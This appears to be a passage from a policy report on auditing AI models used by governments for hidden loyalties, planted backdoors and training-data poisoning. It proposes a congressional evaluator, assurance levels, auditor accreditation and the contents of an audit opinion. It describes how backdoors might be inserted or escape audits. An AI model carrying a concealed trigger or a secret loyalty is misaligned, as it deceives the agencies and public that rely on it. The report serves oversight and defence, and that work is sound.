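| Classified benchmarks under the order | Hacking ability | No |
| Voluntary framework of August 2026 | Hacking ability before release | The government has disclosed no such test |
| GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the order created | Weaknesses in software | No, though it may learn of flaws in the software around a model |
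| NIST's AITE | Performance on set tasks | No |

An agency should therefore not accept a supplier's participation in any of these programmes as evidence of integrity.

One federal evaluation has come closer, by testing a foreign rival's models for systematic bias. In September 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives about four times as often as American models did.

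### The case for an evaluator under Congress

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that the executive branch has good reason to look for a loyalty to China or to an AI company, but not for a loyalty to itself. The think tank's argument has four steps:

1. Officials in every branch of government increasingly rely on the same few models.
2. Every institution now placed to evaluate those models, such as CAISI and the NSA, belongs to the executive branch.
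3. The executive has great power over the companies. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them, each worth up to $200 million. Other departments control chip exports, antitrust cases and the security approvals that companies need to sell to agencies.
4. No official has to ask for a loyalty. Companies that depend on a regulator learn to anticipate its preferences, and an evaluator that judges a model's behaviour can also shape it.

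Events in 2026 support the third step. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, it gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the result is licensing in practice, even though the June order says that it authorises no mandatory licensing. The think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Both episodes show that the executive can control when companies release a model, but they are not evidence that an official has asked for a hidden loyalty.

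The Foundation for American Innovation proposes that Congress create an evaluator in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, or in a new body with similar protection from the executive branch. The evaluator would have legal authority to test the models that government offices use, and would report to Congress and publish results where possible. Until then, independent researchers could test the commercial products that congressional staff already use.

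The think tank expects AI companies to cooperate, because a company pressured to insert a backdoor could truthfully reply that auditors would detect it. This overstates what auditing can do, since auditors have missed many planted behaviours. A company could truthfully say only that an outsider might find the backdoor, though that may still deter a cautious official.

### Objections to the proposal

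Legislative auditors may lack the expertise, but they have examined algorithms before. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit published *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*. It checked governance, data and models, privacy, computer security and ethics, and found that three of the nine algorithms met all its basic requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks including bias, data leaks, unauthorised access and poor control over performance. The police did not check their crime-prediction system for bias, and the office responsible for passports couldn't independently verify that its algorithm judged photographs correctly.

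Those findings show that auditors can uncover serious weaknesses by examining an agency's controls. But the Dutch auditors were not looking for hidden behaviour in a language model, and GAO would need specialists to do that. Employing twenty specialists at a full cost of $500,000 each would come to $10 million a year, or 1.25% of the $800 million ceiling on the Pentagon's four agreements.

GAO could also hire outside experts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. It suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they take no money from AI developers. But the Defense Department sponsors several of them,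 so they would be a weak check on its leaders.

Classified systems are harder for auditors to access. GAO employs people with security clearances, but it can't sue for records about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Testing the commercial version of a model instead would not be enough. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers keep many versions of a model, including some for particular customers, and that an audit of the best-known version can miss a riskier one. A hidden loyalty might be present only in the version on the classified network. Congress would have to give named, cleared evaluators the right to examine that version and require public notice whenever an agency refused them.

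Some duplication is necessary, because an evaluator that reused the executive's tests would miss whatever those tests miss. But the new body needn't repeat the tests of hacking ability. It could also save money by examining weights that many agencies share once, rather than separately for each agency. If 30 agencies used the same model, a $300,000 evaluation would cost each $10,000, although each would still have to test its own system prompt and settings.

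The most serious objection to the proposal is the risk of political capture, which it doesn't address. The majority in Congress could direct the evaluator to look only for loyalties to its opponents, or cut the evaluator's budget after an embarrassing finding. Congress could make this harder by funding the evaluator for several years at a time and giving the minority the power to commission tests. The evaluator could also record a hash of its list of suspected principals before testing and publish the list afterwards. Anyone could then check that it had tested for loyalty to leaders of both parties in the same way.

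These protections are weakest when one party controls both Congress and the White House, and foreign evaluators may help then. The UK's AISI tests American models and has little reason to protect a US president. But it depends on American companies for access, and its government may not want a quarrel with the US.

Supreme Court rulings also limit where Congress can put the evaluator. Caputo explains that in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. An independent commission inside the executive branch would therefore offer little protection. Congress could put the evaluator in the legislative branch, but in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. An evaluator there could test a model and report its findings,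 but it probably couldn't order an agency to stop using the model.

The proposal is still worth adopting, because an evaluator that Congress might misuse is better than none outside the executive, provided it is not the only evaluator.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust. The product isn't necessarily better, because an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The last column of the table below applies the levels to tampering.

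| Level | Access | Duration | Deception it could detect | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Inputs and outputs of several versions, output scores, some internal documents and interviews | Weeks to a few months | Careless errors and claims that simple tests contradict | Rare triggers, and most deliberate deception |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to internals, samples of logs and training data, interviews across the company | Months at least | Inconsistencies between documents, tests and staff accounts | Data the company left out, and a well-coordinated lie |
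| AAL-3, high | All models' weights, detailed logs, authority to examine any area of concern | Several years | Many deliberate attempts to mislead | Deception designed around the auditors' known methods |
| AAL-4, very high | Full understanding of the company's systems, computing hardware and governance | Continuous | Any materially significant deception by the company | Tampering that the company doesn't know about |

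The last entry matters because the levels mainly measure how well an audit resists deception by the company. A developer that unknowingly trained on poisoned documents would not be deceiving anyone. An audit of the developer also would not cover what a customer does with the model, such as a clerk altering the example agency's system prompt the day after its supplier passed an AAL-4 audit.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 with some investment. They did not yet consider AAL-3 or AAL-4 feasible. They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

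The example agency should ask for an AAL-2 audit of its supplier and commission a separate audit of its own release. Because the agency holds the weights, its auditors can examine the model more closely than AAL-2 requires. But they can't learn from the weights whether an executive overruled the security team or whether the supplier ran training it never disclosed. They need logs, records of how the supplier used its computers, and interviews to find that out. If the supplier refuses to provide these, the auditors should report limited assurance about the supplier, however thoroughly they examined the model.

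The military targeting aid needs at least AAL-3, since an enemy state that planted a backdoor would plan for an audit. The auditors would need security clearances, several years of access and protection from the commanders who want the system in service. Until an auditor can reach that level, the department should not treat an AAL-2 report as evidence that nobody deceived the auditors. It should restrict the aid instead, for instance by requiring soldiers to confirm each target using information that hasn't passed through the model. The department will be tempted to skip this restriction because it would slow the aid down, and speed is much of the aid's military value.

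### Accrediting the auditors

Agencies also need a way to tell good auditors from bad ones. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for particular skills. They want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. This body could withdraw accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

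Britain has started more cautiously. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in September 2025, planned a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for AI assessors, and to work on what information they need from companies. The government also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods. This is a reasonable way to build a profession when few technical standards exist. But a voluntary code can't make a supplier open its training records, so a British agency would still have to write that access into the contract.

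Neither plan would show by itself that an auditor can find tampering, so an accreditation body should give applicants the same kind of blind trial that an agency can give its own auditors, and publish the results. The trial needs many models. If an auditor finds 27 of 30 planted behaviours, their true detection rate is probably at least 76%, but that result is only slightly better evidence than finding 10 out of 10. The body would also have to replace the models regularly, because auditors could remember the answers from earlier trials.

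### What an audit opinion should contain

A certificate stating that a model is "safe" or "verified" is of little use to an agency. An opinion on the claims system might contain the following:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Release examined | The manifest's hash, and the servers on which the auditors confirmed it |
| Access received | Weights, activations, fine-tuning data and six staff interviews; the supplier refused access to the base model's training data |
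| Tests | 10,000 ordinary claims without a broken rule, matched cases for 60 names, and a trial on 20 unlabelled copies in which the auditors found nine of ten planted behaviours and flagged one of ten clean copies |
| Limits | Broken rules probably affect no more than six ordinary claims a day; the tests can't exclude a rare trigger or a secret loyalty |
| Unresolved findings | Nobody could say who wrote 300 of the 40,000 fine-tuning examples |
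| Expiry date | Six months after the auditors signed |
| Events that void it | New weights, a file that fails its hash check, a false statement by the supplier, a report that someone poisoned a dataset in the inventory, or an undisclosed payment to the auditors |

Smaller approved changes need not void the whole audit opinion. A new system prompt would suspend the findings about decisions until the usual retest, but the comparison of the weights would still hold. The agency should put the opinion's expiry date in its list of approved releases, so that the servers stop accepting the release after that date. It should book the next audit at least three months before that date, because a late report could leave caseworkers to sort every claim by hand.

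Brundage and colleagues recommend letting the company correct factual errors in a draft without influencing the conclusions. The auditors could allow ten working days for this and list the corrections they rejected. They should send the full opinion directly to the agency's head, the inspector general and the legislature's auditors. The public version can leave out trade secrets and the details of tests, but it should state the audit's limits and describe every unresolved finding at least in general terms.

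The 300 unexplained examples deserve more attention than their small share of the data suggests, because in experiments a few hundred poisoned examples have been enough to plant a backdoor. Two people could read all 300 in a day, but a false decision may look like any other. The supplier could retrain the model without them, but the new release would need new tests. If the agency decides to use the existing release anyway, a named official should sign a statement of the reasons, and the auditors should attach it to their opinion.
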